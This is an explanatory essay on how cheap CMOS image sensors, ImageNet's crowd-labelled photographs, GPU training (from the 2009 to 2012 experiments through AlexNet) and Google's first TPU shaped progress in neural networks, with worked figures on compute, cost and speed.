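An image sensor is a chip with a grid of light-sensitive spots called pixels. Light knocks electrons loose in the silicon, and each pixel collects them during the exposure, so a bright part of the scene leaves more charge than a dark one. The camera then measures the charge in every pixel.

In a charge-coupled device (CCD), which Willard Boyle and George Smith invented at Bell Labs in 1969, the charge travels to the measuring circuit. Electrodes on the chip create small pockets in the silicon that hold electrons. Switching the voltages on neighboring electrodes in sequence moves a pocket and its electrons across the chip. The chip moves every row down one step, which pushes the bottom row into a separate register. The register carries that row, pixel by pixel, to an amplifier at the corner, which turns each packet of charge into a voltage before the next row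 moves down.

Fossum, Teranishi and Theuwissen (2024), in *Digital Image Sensor Evolution and New Frontiers*, work through an example with 3,072 columns and 2,048 rows. The packet in the farthest corner passes four electrodes for each row and three for each column:

2,048 × 4 + 3,072 × 3 = 17,408 transfers

About 98% of the charge arrives if each transfer keeps 99.9999% of the electrons, but only 18% arrives if each keeps 99.99%. Charging and discharging the electrodes to make these transfers takes 72 millijoules per picture in this example, or 2.2 watts at 30 pictures a second.

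CCDs were expensive because they had to transfer charge almost perfectly. This required electrodes less than a quarter of a micrometer apart, so manufacturers built them from several overlapping layers, and short circuits between the layers ruined many chips. The process was also poorly suited to making other circuits, so a CCD camera needed extra chips to drive the sensor and digitize its output.

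### Reading each pixel in place

CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) is the standard technology for making processors and memory. Around 1990, two university groups in Edinburgh and Linköping used it to build very cheap cameras with a simple switch in each pixel. The switch connected the pixel to a long shared wire, which made the pixel's tiny charge hard to measure at the far end. Fossum (1997), in *CMOS Image Sensors*, puts this design's typical error at about 250 electrons, compared with fewer than 20 for a commercial CCD.

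Eric Fossum joined NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in 1990 to improve CCDs for interplanetary spacecraft, which needed smaller cameras that used less power. His team instead put an amplifier inside every pixel of a CMOS chip and demonstrated the first device in 1993. The charge moved only once, from the light-sensitive area to a measuring point in the same pixel. The amplifier then sent a voltage across the chip with little degradation.

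Millions of separate amplifiers are never identical, and their differences would show up as a fixed pattern over the picture. JPL borrowed a correction method from CCDs. The circuit first empties the measuring point and records its voltage, then lets in the charge from the light and records the voltage again. The difference between the two readings is the signal. If one amplifier reads 12 millivolts too high, both readings include that error and the subtraction removes it. By 1997, Fossum was reporting errors as low as five electrons.

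Modern CMOS sensors usually read a whole row of pixels at a time, each column through its own wire. The textbook chapter *Pixels and sensors* (2025) notes that rows further down the picture are therefore captured slightly later, which makes telephone poles photographed from a fast train appear to lean.

In 1968 Peter Noble, an engineer at the British company Plessey, had already described a pixel with its own amplifier, but transistors were then far too large. According to Fossum, JPL's low-noise pixel is about 20 times as wide as the smallest feature a factory can make, so a pixel of 10 micrometers needs features of half a micrometer. El Gamal and Eltoukhy (2005) write that until the early 1990s a CMOS pixel had room for only one transistor. Makers of processors and memory had paid for the shrinking of transistors that made room for more. Cheap cameras and cheap computing therefore had a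 common cause, which makes it harder to credit AI progress to one or the other.

Camera chips share a technology with processors, but chip factories had to make changes to produce good ones. Theuwissen (2021), in *There's More to the Picture Than Meets the Eye*, explains that high image quality soon required a dedicated process, with extra steps for the light-sensitive parts and layers of color filters and tiny lenses. This process remained compatible with ordinary CMOS, and manufacturers have converted memory factories to it.

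### Price, power and numbers sold

By Fossum's figures, a CCD camera's electronics typically used 1 to 5 watts in the 1990s, while a CMOS camera system used 10 to 50 milliwatts. This difference, at least twentyfold, determined whether a camera could run on a phone's battery.

JPL's *New Imaging Sensor Shrinks Cameras to the Size of a Chip* (1995) gives a price of about $1,000 per million pixels for CCDs and a potential cost below $200 for CMOS. The first figure applies to small production runs, and the second was a projection by an inventor whose laboratory was looking for licensees. The same announcement says manufacturing costs at the time differed by a factor of about three. Later prices are stronger evidence. Theuwissen calculates an average of $2.90 per CMOS sensor in 2020. *CMOS imaging sensors market bounces back to growth* (2025) reports 2024 sales of $23.2 billion, or about $3.30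 per sensor for roughly seven billion units. The average has stopped falling because buyers now choose better sensors for the same money.

Fossum and a colleague founded Photobit in 1995 to sell the technology, and its first markets included webcams and cameras small enough to swallow. Phones then created far greater demand. Manufacturers shipped over 230 million image sensors of all kinds in 2004, according to El Gamal and Eltoukhy. By 2013 they were making more than a billion CMOS sensors a year, and by March 2026 about seven billion, according to NASA's *Technology Originally Developed for Space Missions Now Integral to Everyday Life*. Yole Group's *Camera modules reimagined* also counts seven billion camera modules for 2024, about 96% of them for phones and other consumer products and more than 250 million for vehicles.

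Forecasters overestimated how fast CCDs would disappear and how fast CMOS sensor shipments would grow. Fossum asked in the subtitle of *Active Pixel Sensors* (1993) whether CCDs were dinosaurs, but Sony did not announce the end of its CCD production until 2015. Evertiq's *CMOS image sensors to regain strength after slowing in 2020* (2021) reports that the market researchers IC Insights expected shipments to double from 6.7 billion in 2020 to 13.5 billion in 2025. NASA's figure suggests that they hardly grew.

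### How ImageNet was built

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong et al., 2009) estimated that the photo-sharing site Flickr alone held more than three billion pictures. A learning system could do little with them because nobody had reliably recorded what they showed.

The Princeton group took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. For example, it places huskies under working dogs, dogs and carnivores. The researchers searched for each concept's synonyms on several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the group varied the wording ("whippet", "whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per category.

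Only about one search result in ten was right, so the group hired people to sort them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay. Workers saw a definition and a set of pictures and marked those that contained the object. Several workers judged each picture, and the number of votes required depended on the category. The group first had at least ten people judge a sample, then calculated how reliable a given set of votes was. Two votes in favor and none against made a picture 97% likely to show a cat, but only 83% likely to show a Burmese cat. Workers kept voting on each remaining picture until it reached a set level of confidence. Other people checked 80 categories and found 99.7% of the labels correct.

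The first release of ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. At 10,000 candidates per category, people had looked through more than 52 million images to select them. Even with only two one-second judgments per image, that is about 29,000 hours of work, or more than 14 years for one person working full time.

Deng and colleagues planned for ImageNet to reach about 50 million pictures within two years. Five years later it had 14,197,122 in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). A general shortage of photographs can hardly explain the shortfall, although photographs of unusual subjects were scarce. About a fifth of the original categories had very few pictures, in some cases because there were few on the web.

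Most researchers used only a subset of ImageNet, which the organizers prepared for a yearly competition that began in 2010. This subset had 1,000 categories and about 1.4 million pictures, including those held back for testing.

### Which sensors took the pictures?

Many early digital cameras used CCDs, and every picture in ImageNet's first release dates from 2009 or before, so the dataset can't be credited simply to JPL's sensor.

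In 2005, El Gamal and Eltoukhy listed phones, computer cameras and high-end cameras among the products that used CMOS, but not ordinary compact cameras. PetaPixel's *The 60-Year History of Digital Image Sensors As Told By Those Involved* notes that Canon sold a professional CMOS camera in 2002, while Nikon still used a CCD in its 2009 D3000. Sony, a leading maker of both types, began to favor CMOS in 2006. Some photographs on the web were scans of film.

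Nobody seems to have published a count of ImageNet pictures by sensor type. Pictures that still carry their metadata could be counted, because the record a camera stores with each photograph usually names the camera model. *SNAP* (2025), a study of how camera settings affect computer vision, used metadata from ImageNet and other collections to examine exposure and date, but did not separate the pictures by sensor type. Going by what was on sale, CCDs probably took a large share of the 2009 pictures, perhaps most. The CMOS share would have risen in later additions. ImageNet therefore depended more on cheap digital cameras in general than on the camera on a chip.

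ImageNet did not depend on high-resolution sensors. Its pictures averaged about 400 by 350 pixels, or 140,000 pixels each, and researchers commonly shrank them to 256 by 256. In 1997, Fossum described cameras with 300,000 pixels as very inexpensive, though they took only black-and-white pictures.

### What more pictures buy

Deng and colleagues ran an early test of whether the paid labeling improved image recognition. They took photographs of 16 kinds of animal from another collection. For each photograph, a program found the 100 most similar pictures in ImageNet and used their labels as votes to identify the animal. The program recognized the animals better with the checked pictures than with the raw search results. A different method that used the pictures at full size did better still. Both methods compare a new picture directly with stored ones, so the test could not show how wrong labels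 would affect a neural network.

A Google team led by Chen Sun tested that in 2017, in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*. The team trained networks on 300 million pictures and then adapted the networks to standard tasks. Software had labeled the pictures from web signals, and roughly a fifth of the labels were wrong. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase brought roughly the same improvement. On ImageNet's test, a network that started with the 300 million pictures reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for one trained only on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training pictures.

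Training on more than 200 times as many pictures removed about one error in 13. With gains this small, cheaper cameras can add little once pictures are plentiful. Yearly sensor shipments grew about 30-fold between 2004 and 2024. If each tenfold increase in usable pictures brings the same improvement, and their supply had also grown 30-fold, the gain would be perhaps one and a half times that improvement.

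By 2025 the supply of ordinary web pictures had largely stopped limiting performance on standard tests. Xiao Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models on 100 billion pairs of pictures and text, and found that scores on many common benchmarks, which mostly reflect Western content, rose little beyond 10 billion pairs. Scores still rose on tasks about other cultures and less widely used languages, because rare subjects appear often enough only in a very large collection.

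The content of the pictures can also be a limit. *SNAP* found that most ImageNet photographs were more than a decade old, and that many models trained on the collection recognized fewer than 30% of the phones in its test. The phones pictured in ImageNet are old. Across the collections in the study, 72% of the photographs with metadata used automatic exposure, and camera settings clustered around a few common values. Adding seven billion sensors a year does not correct this unless someone collects the new pictures, including those taken in unusual conditions. Video is also limited for robotics, because footage of a hand at work does not record how hard it grips.

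### Were cheap sensors the cause?

People took billions of photographs a year on film, and almost none reached a computer-vision laboratory. Digital cameras made each picture a file from the start. Cheap sensors were probably necessary for a collection as varied as ImageNet, since scanning millions of prints would have cost far too much. But the sensors alone were not enough, because researchers could use a picture only after its owner had put it online and a search engine could find it.

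Image collections from the same years show how much depended on labeling. PASCAL VOC, the leading competition before ImageNet's, used carefully labeled photographs. It grew from 19,737 pictures in 2010 to 21,738 in 2012, with 20 categories throughout. ImageNet's competition started in 2010 with 1,461,406 pictures. Both groups could draw on the same cameras and web, so sensor prices cannot explain the 74-fold difference in 2010. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the collection was too large for a small group of annotators to label, and that they had to design new ways of dividing the work among paid outside workers.

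TinyImages, a 2008 collection, had 80 million web pictures that no one had checked by hand. Deng and colleagues estimated that only 10% to 25% of the pictures matched their labels. This is a weaker comparison because the pictures were only 32 pixels on a side, too small to show much detail.

Later work, like Google's automatic labels before it, reduced the need for paid labeling. In *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019), researchers searched the tags that Flickr users had given their own photographs and found 1.45 million pictures for 100 ImageNet categories, 11 times as many as ImageNet's training set had for those categories. Automatic labeling could still depend on earlier human work, so they avoided Google's image search, whose algorithms had been trained on pictures that people had labeled.

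The timing also suggests that sensor prices were not the main control on progress. ImageNet appeared sixteen years after JPL's first device, and the competition's pictures had been available for two years when a neural network trained on graphics processors sharply reduced the error rate in 2012.

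## Graphics processors and the image-recognition results of 2009 to 2012

AlexNet, the network that cut the error rate in 2012, was trained on two gaming graphics cards. Experiments in 2009 and 2010 had already measured how much such cards could speed up training and tested whether the extra speed made networks more accurate.

### Why a chip for games suited neural networks

A computer game describes a scene as many triangles. The computer multiplies the position of each triangle's corners by a 4 by 4 grid of numbers to find where they appear from the player's viewpoint, then calculates the color of every pixel. These calculations are nearly identical and rarely depend on one another, so a chip can do many of them at once. The same is true within a layer of a neural network, because no unit's output depends on another's in the same layer.

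Video game players paid for the development of these chips. In *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021) count more than 60 companies founded to sell 3D graphics hardware for personal computers. From 2001, game developers could write short programs, called shaders, that ran on Nvidia's chips. A few years later, an Nvidia GeForce 6 had a peak speed of 108 billion FLOP/s, compared with 8 billion for an ordinary processor of the time.

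Anyone who wanted that speed for other work had to express the problem as a graphics task, storing the data as surface patterns on triangles and reading the answer back as pixels. Several groups ran neural networks this way between 2004 and 2006, with modest gains. Nvidia removed the need for this with CUDA, a programming language similar to C, which it introduced with its G80 chip in November 2006 and released in 2007. The G80 reached 346 billion FLOP/s and had a memory bandwidth of 86 gigabytes per second.

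The next generation's GTX 280 had 240 small cores in 30 groups of eight. Each group shared 16 kilobytes of very fast memory, and all the cores could use the card's one gigabyte of main memory. When one set of calculations had to wait for data, the chip switched to another that was ready, so it lost little time. The link to the rest of the computer was the weak point. A program that kept sending data back and forth could lose most of the card's advantage, so researchers learned to keep all the weights on the card and send training examples over in large blocks.

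### Training 70 times faster

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) at Stanford tested the GTX 280 on deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabeled pictures. For each picture, the program works out which units respond, uses them to reconstruct the picture, and adjusts the weights to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. They wanted to train a network with 100 million weights, while the published deep belief networks that they looked up had between 1.6 and 3.8 million.

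They cut small patches out of natural photographs and fed them in 192 at a time. For comparison they ran the same training on a dual-core 3.16-gigahertz processor, using the faster of two highly optimized mathematics libraries. These are the times to process one million patches:

| Weights in the layer | Dual-core processor | GTX 280 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 |
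| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 |

Most of the jump in speedup from 16 to 68 came from the processor getting slower per weight. Between the second and third rows, the layer grew about ninefold, while the GPU's time grew 7.5-fold and the processor's time grew 31-fold. A processor program better suited to large layers might have narrowed the gap. Raina and colleagues instead attribute the rising speedup to the larger matrices, which a GPU can divide among more threads.

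The speedup also depended on the method. For networks whose units connected only to small patches of the picture, the GPU was about 10 times faster. For sparse coding, a rival technique that describes each picture as a combination of a few building blocks, it was 5 to 15 times faster, but only after the team designed a new algorithm for it. The team could train a four-layer network with about 100 million weights in around a day instead of several weeks. However, they measured only time, so the experiment did not show whether the larger networks would recognize anything better.

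### A digit record with old algorithms

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), a group in Lugano, Switzerland, studied accuracy in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. By then, most of the leading methods on MNIST were elaborate. Some added support vector machines, and others trained each layer separately before training the whole network. Plain networks with many layers had a poor reputation, and the group wanted to know whether they deserved it or had just never been trained for long enough.

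The networks were simple. Every unit in one layer fed every unit in the next, and the group trained them with ordinary backpropagation. Before each pass through the data, the program slightly rotated, stretched and warped all the digits, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice. The group therefore had a nearly endless supply of examples without having to label more images.

Accuracy improved as the networks grew. The smallest, with 1.34 million weights, misread 0.49% of the test digits, and the largest, with 12.11 million, misread 0.35%. A deeper network with nine layers of 1,000 units and 8.86 million weights misread 0.44%, so extra layers alone did not account for the gain. The largest network trained for 114.5 hours on a GTX 280 graphics card, which ran it about 40 times faster than the computer's processor. Training on the processor would have taken roughly half a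 year.

The previous record was 0.39%, so the new one meant 35 wrong digits out of 10,000 instead of 39. Chance alone typically shifts a count of that size by about six, so the difference could be due to chance. A firmer result is that plain networks had halved their error rate from 0.70% in 2003 and now matched the elaborate methods. Only the last few tenths of a percent needed the GPU. Networks of this size got below 1% in under two hours on the GPU, equivalent to about three days on a CPU.

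Memory bandwidth limited the speed of this training more than arithmetic did. The program updated all 12.11 million weights, which take up 48 megabytes at four bytes each, after every digit. It read them once to compute the answer and once to work backward, then read and wrote them again for the update, moving about 194 megabytes per digit. At the 115 gigabytes per second that the group measured in one part of the program, this takes 1.7 milliseconds, which allows about 7 billion weight updates per second. Cireşan and colleagues report up to 5 billion. At six FLOP per update, that rate is 30 billion FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the peak speed of even the older G80. Raina and colleagues, using the same model of card as Cireşan's group, handled about five times as many weights per second because they used each weight they fetched for 192 examples.

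The Lugano group concluded that hardware progress may matter more than advances in algorithms and software. The MNIST evidence supports this conclusion, since backpropagation was already more than 20 years old. But digits are an unusually favorable case, because a warped 7 is still a 7, so a program can generate any number of training examples. Warping a few photographs cannot produce examples of a thousand kinds of object.

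### AlexNet

ImageNet supplied those photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, worked with their adviser Geoffrey Hinton on a convolutional network for the competition's 1.2 million training pictures. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try it in 2011, and Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. The computer had two Nvidia GTX 580 cards with three gigabytes of memory each.

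The network had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers, 650,000 units and 60 million weights. In *ImageNet classification with deep convolutional neural networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report that the network's five best guesses missed the right answer for 17.0% of the competition's 2010 pictures. A variant entered in the 2012 competition had an error rate of 15.3% on the same measure, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

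Some of AlexNet's methods were recent. Its units output zero when their summed input was negative and the sum itself when it was positive, which made training faster than with the S-shaped function of earlier networks. The team also used dropout, a new technique that switches off units at random during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates AlexNet's training compute in two ways. The first counts operations:

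1. Running one picture through the network takes 0.75 billion multiply-accumulates, or 1.5 billion FLOP.
2. Working backward to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, for a total of 4.5 billion FLOP.
3. One pass through 1.2 million pictures takes 5.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.
4. The team made about 90 passes, which comes to 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The usual rule of six FLOP per weight per example would give a total 12.5 times too low, because a convolutional network reuses weights across the image.

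The second method uses the training time of five to six days. Two cards with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s each, running for 5.5 days at an assumed third of that peak, perform 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The close agreement with the first method is partly luck, since OpenAI warns that the second can easily be off by a factor of two.

Dividing the same total by the speed of other hardware gives a rough idea of how long that hardware would have taken. A quad-core desktop processor of 2012 had a theoretical peak of about 220 billion FLOP/s, and OpenAI assumes that processors reach 17% of their peak in practice. LeCun puts a typical workstation of the mid-1990s at 10 million FLOP/s. McCartor's simulated board of eight CNAPS chips made 2.4 billion weight updates per second, which is equivalent to 14 billion FLOP/s, though in less exact arithmetic.

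| Hardware | Speed in use | Time for AlexNet's training |
|---|---|---|
| Two GTX 580 cards | 1 trillion FLOP/s | 5.4 days |
| Quad-core processor, 2012 | 37 billion FLOP/s | 5 months |
| Eight CNAPS chips, early 1990s | 14 billion FLOP/s | 13 months |
| Research workstation, 1995 | 10 million FLOP/s | 1,500 years |

The figure for the 2012 processor is somewhat optimistic. If each GTX 580 was 40 times as fast as a processor, the ratio Cireşan and colleagues measured with older parts, the run would have taken about 14 months on the processor. The CNAPS figure is hypothetical because the eight chips could hold only 2 million of AlexNet's 60 million weights, and holding all of them would have required 229 chips. The project would have been infeasible on the 1995 workstation.

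In 2012, a single training run without a GPU was slow but possible, and the larger obstacle was having to repeat it. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. That was enough time for about 66 consecutive runs of five and a half days with GPUs, but only two runs of five months without them.

A rich company could get around this with more processors. In the same year, Google researchers trained a network on frames from YouTube videos using 16,000 processor cores. By the estimates above, that many cores could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in about an hour, though exchanging data between machines would have made training take much longer. According to *Building High-Level Features*, their paper on the experiment, most researchers shrank their datasets and networks to finish training in a practical time. Another team soon repeated the work on GPUs, as described in *Deep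 Learning with COTS HPC Systems*. Later accounts differ on how many GPUs it used, from four to 48, but even 48 would fit in a small laboratory. In 2012, GPUs mattered mainly because they let groups with less money do this research.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 researchers could reach AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute. With the methods of 2019, the five months of training on a 2012 processor would have become about three and a half days, so an ordinary desktop computer without a GPU would have been enough. GPUs were still necessary, because researchers found those methods through years of experiments that ran mostly on GPUs.

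### What filled the years after CUDA

AlexNet won the ImageNet competition about five and a half years after Nvidia released CUDA, and roughly eight years after the first neural networks ran on graphics chips. Dally and colleagues write that algorithms and large datasets already existed and only fast hardware was missing. However, they date ImageNet to 2005 or earlier, and it was first released in 2009. Nobody could have trained AlexNet on any hardware in the first two years after CUDA's release, because the pictures had not yet been labelled.

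The chips also improved during the wait. A GTX 580 had more than four times the peak speed of a G80, so training AlexNet on two G80s would have taken about 25 days instead of five and a half, which was still feasible. Memory may have been a tighter limit, since a GTX 280 had a third as much as each of Krizhevsky's cards.

By 2010, the competition's pictures, CUDA and graphics cards with more than a gigabyte of memory were all available. Yet Hsu writes that the best systems improved only marginally in the competition's first two years. Hardware and data therefore don't explain the delay between 2010 and 2012 very well.

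Software was part of the reason. CUDA was a general-purpose language, so anyone who wanted a fast convolutional network had to write the low-level code themselves. Krizhevsky had written such a program, cuda-convnet, for a set of much smaller images, and then extended it to use several GPUs. Few people had the skill to write this kind of code. David Kirk, then Nvidia's chief scientist, had helped set up a university course on parallel programming because most scientific software ran one step at a time.

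The rest was probably a lack of belief in the method. Before AlexNet, almost none of the leading computer-vision papers used neural networks. The Lugano group won four image-recognition contests in 2011 with DanNet, a convolutional network trained on GPUs, but the datasets were small and the field paid little attention. When Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at a conference in Florence in October 2012, experienced vision researchers were still unconvinced, with some reason, since neural networks had disappointed before and their own methods had held the lead. The 11-point margin changed this within a few years.

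It also changed spending. OpenAI estimates that the training compute of prominent AI systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with chip progress, and every 3.4 months in the years that followed. Growth sped up because researchers used more chips at once and their employers were willing to pay for them.

### The hardware lottery

LeCun had suggested that the available hardware limits which ideas researchers consider. Hooker (2020) extended this argument in *The Hardware Lottery*, in which a research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is neural networks, which lost this lottery for decades. The essential algorithms existed by the late 1980s, but general-purpose processors were poor at multiplying large matrices, and much of the specialized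 AI hardware of the time was built to run languages for logical reasoning. In Hooker's account, neural networks succeeded only when researchers repurposed graphics processors, which were designed for games.

Cireşan's experiment is good evidence for this part of the argument, because the same plain network that had looked like a dead end became one of the best methods available once it could train 40 times faster. Researchers had developed the more elaborate methods partly to get by with less computing, and for years the success of those methods looked like proof that plain backpropagation was inadequate.

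Raina's experiment shows how a chip can speed up one method more than another. On the same card, deep belief networks ran up to 73 times faster and sparse coding at most 15 times faster. A researcher who had found the two methods equally promising in 2008 would have had a strong practical reason to drop sparse coding in 2009, even though what each method could learn had not changed.

Hooker overstates some of the history. LeCun's group trained networks with several layers on ordinary processors in the 1980s and 1990s, and banks used the result to read checks, though Hooker writes that such training wasn't possible. Calling the GPU a fluke is also only half right, because Nvidia intended it for heavy parallel arithmetic, even if neural networks were an unexpected use. Nvidia began working in 2003 with researchers who wanted to use graphics chips for general computation, and designed the G80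 with that in mind.

Hooker's warning about the present is harder to test. The warning is that as chips become more specialized, ideas that need different operations become more expensive to try. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to help computers recognize objects from different angles. In a 2019 paper, Barham and Isard found that these networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Their finding does not establish that capsule networks would have beaten convolutional ones if they had run well on those chips.

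Other writers extend the argument to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) calls it the ultimate winner of the GPU era because its computation becomes matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly, and argues that this speed hides how many examples the Transformer needs. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) is more cautious. It says the lottery made some designs cheap enough to attract more experiments, tools and money, and that their popularity could then be mistaken for theoretical superiority, but that this does not prove the alternatives were better.

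A good reply, made in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025), is that algorithms that match the hardware well can grow larger and therefore get better results. On this view, fitting the hardware is a merit, because a method that does ten times as much useful work for the same money is better for anyone paying for it.

AlexNet supports the reply. It was more accurate than the runner-up on the same pictures, and the judges gave no credit for using a GPU. Raina and colleagues cite a 2008 program that trained support vector machines on GPUs, so a leading rival method could also use this hardware four years before AlexNet. If running on a GPU were enough to win, that method should have done better. The comparison is incomplete, because support vector machines may have gained less from GPUs or made poorer use of more data. But the ability to keep improving with more data and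 computing is itself a strength of neural networks, and it would be an advantage on any fast hardware.

The reply is convincing about which method a researcher with a GPU should have chosen in 2012. It is less convincing about which chips to build next, because the hardware is then no longer fixed. According to *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), concentrating on what runs well on current hardware speeds up progress but can also delay ideas that need different hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for hardware that does not exist yet, partly to create a market for it.

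Following that advice is expensive. By Hooker's figures, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million to develop, and few companies will spend that much on a method with no commercial use. Hooker admits that this leaves little evidence about whether a rejected idea would have succeeded with different hardware.

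## Google's TPU and the return of special-purpose chips

In 2013, Google expected its services to need far more neural-network computing than its data centers could supply, so it built a special-purpose chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The TPU multiplies matrices and does little else. It went into service in 2015. Google has since announced eight generations, Amazon has built a rival line called Trainium, and Nvidia has put similar circuits into its GPUs.

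### Three minutes of speech a day

Google engineers had discussed special chips for their data centers since 2006. They concluded that the few programs that would benefit could run almost for free on the spare capacity of ordinary servers (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*).

The engineers changed their minds in 2013, after calculating that Google would have to double its data centers if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Neural networks had made speech recognition much more accurate, but expanding that much with ordinary processors would have been very expensive. The company bought GPUs for training and rushed to build its own chip for inference, aiming for ten times the performance of a GPU at the same cost. The team started with rewirable FPGAs but dropped them because they could not compete with GPUs. It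 designed, tested, built and installed the TPU in 15 months.

The networks therefore worked before the chip existed. The first TPU could not train networks, and Google built it to make running them cheap enough to offer to everyone. It soon ran parts of Google's search ranking and translation, as well as AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at the board game Go.

### How a systolic array multiplies

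The TPU's core is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers through which data move one step at a time. Inputs travel from left to right, and running sums travel from top to bottom. Each multiplier holds one weight, multiplies it by the incoming input, and adds the product to the sum from above.

A 2 by 2 grid shows this. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two units. The first unit's weights, 2 and 1, go in the left column, and the second unit's weights, 3 and 4, go in the right column. The chip processes two examples, with inputs (5, 6) and (1, 2). The first input of each example enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one cycle later, as the sum from the top row arrives.

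| Cycle | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 3) | Bottom left (weight 1) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 2 = 10 | | | |
| 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 10 + 6 × 1 = **16** | |
| 3 | | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 + 2 × 1 = **4** | 15 + 6 × 4 = **39** |
| 4 | | | | 3 + 2 × 4 = **11** |

The results in bold, 16 and 39 for the first example and 4 and 11 for the second, leave the bottom of the grid. The chip fetched each input once and used it twice. With more examples, a new one would enter on every cycle and all four multipliers would stay busy.

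The TPU's grid is 256 by 256, so it uses each fetched input 256 times. It has 65,536 multipliers, and each does one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, in each of 700 million cycles a second:

65,536 × 700,000,000 × 2 = 91.8 trillion operations per second

Google rounds this to 92 trillion. The GPU Google used for comparison could do 2.8 trillion. The TPU has room for so many multipliers because they work with 8-bit whole numbers. According to figures Nvidia's Dally showed in a 2022 talk, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication and addition together take 4.6 picojoules in an older manufacturing process. Multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers and adding the result to a 32-bit whole number, as the TPU does, takes 0.3 picojoules and about 1/28 of the chip area.

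### What the first TPU achieved

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two chips in the same data centers, an 18-core Intel Haswell processor and one of the two processors on an Nvidia K80 card. They used six programs that represented 95% of Google's neural-network inference. On average, weighted by how much Google used each program, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the Haswell and 15 times as fast as the K80. The gains varied widely. One image network ran 71 times as fast on the TPU as on the Haswell, while one network for sequences such as text ran only 1.2 times as fast, no faster than on the K80.

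When the whole server's power is counted, the TPU did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the Haswell and 14 to 16 times as much as the K80. When the host processor's power is excluded, it did 41 to 83 times as much as the Haswell and 25 to 29 times as much as the K80.

These ratios somewhat overstate the TPU's advantage, because the Haswell ran the programs in floating point. When the team rewrote one program to use 8-bit numbers on the Haswell, it ran about 3.5 times faster. If every program had gained as much, the ratios would have been 12 to 24 instead of 41 to 83. Even so, a twelvefold advantage is unusually large for chips from the same period.

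Much of the TPU's advantage came from its performance under response-time limits. The developers of one program required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the Haswell and the K80 could process only 16 requests at a time, and produced about 5,500 and 13,500 answers a second, respectively. The TPU could process 200 requests at a time and produced 225,000 answers a second.

On average, the six programs reached only 21.4 trillion operations a second, less than a quarter of the TPU's peak, mainly because memory was slow. The chip could read 34 gigabytes of weights a second, so loading the grid's 65,536 one-byte weights took 1.9 microseconds, or about 1,350 cycles. To stay busy while the next weights arrived, the grid needed 1,350 examples for each set of weights. The program with the 7-millisecond limit supplied 200, enough to keep the grid busy for about 15% of the cycles,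 and the chip's counters recorded 12.7%.

The team also simulated changes to the design. A 512 by 512 grid would have had four times the peak speed, but the programs would have run slightly slower on average. In one program, the existing grid loads a 600 by 600 matrix of weights in nine pieces, which take about 2 microseconds each, or 18 in total. The larger grid would need only four pieces, but each would take four times as long to load, for a total of 32 microseconds. Replacing the memory with the type used in the K80 would have made the TPU about three times as fast with the same number of multipliers.

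### Why specialization worked this time

Synapse-1, a neural computer from the early 1990s, already had systolic multipliers. From 1995, speech researchers used 25 SPERT-II workstations, each with a custom chip that ran their networks 25 times as fast as an ordinary workstation. These machines worked well, but nobody needed many of them.

Google was both the maker and the buyer, so it did not have to persuade customers, as the makers of CNAPS did in the 1990s. It also needed enough chips to spread out the cost of development. If a chip costs $50 million to develop, that adds $2 million to the cost of each machine when 25 are built, but only $500 to the cost of each chip when 100,000 are made. The company's history suggests that demand mattered most. Google had the money and engineers for a special chip from 2006, but built one only when it saw that voice search could double its data centers.

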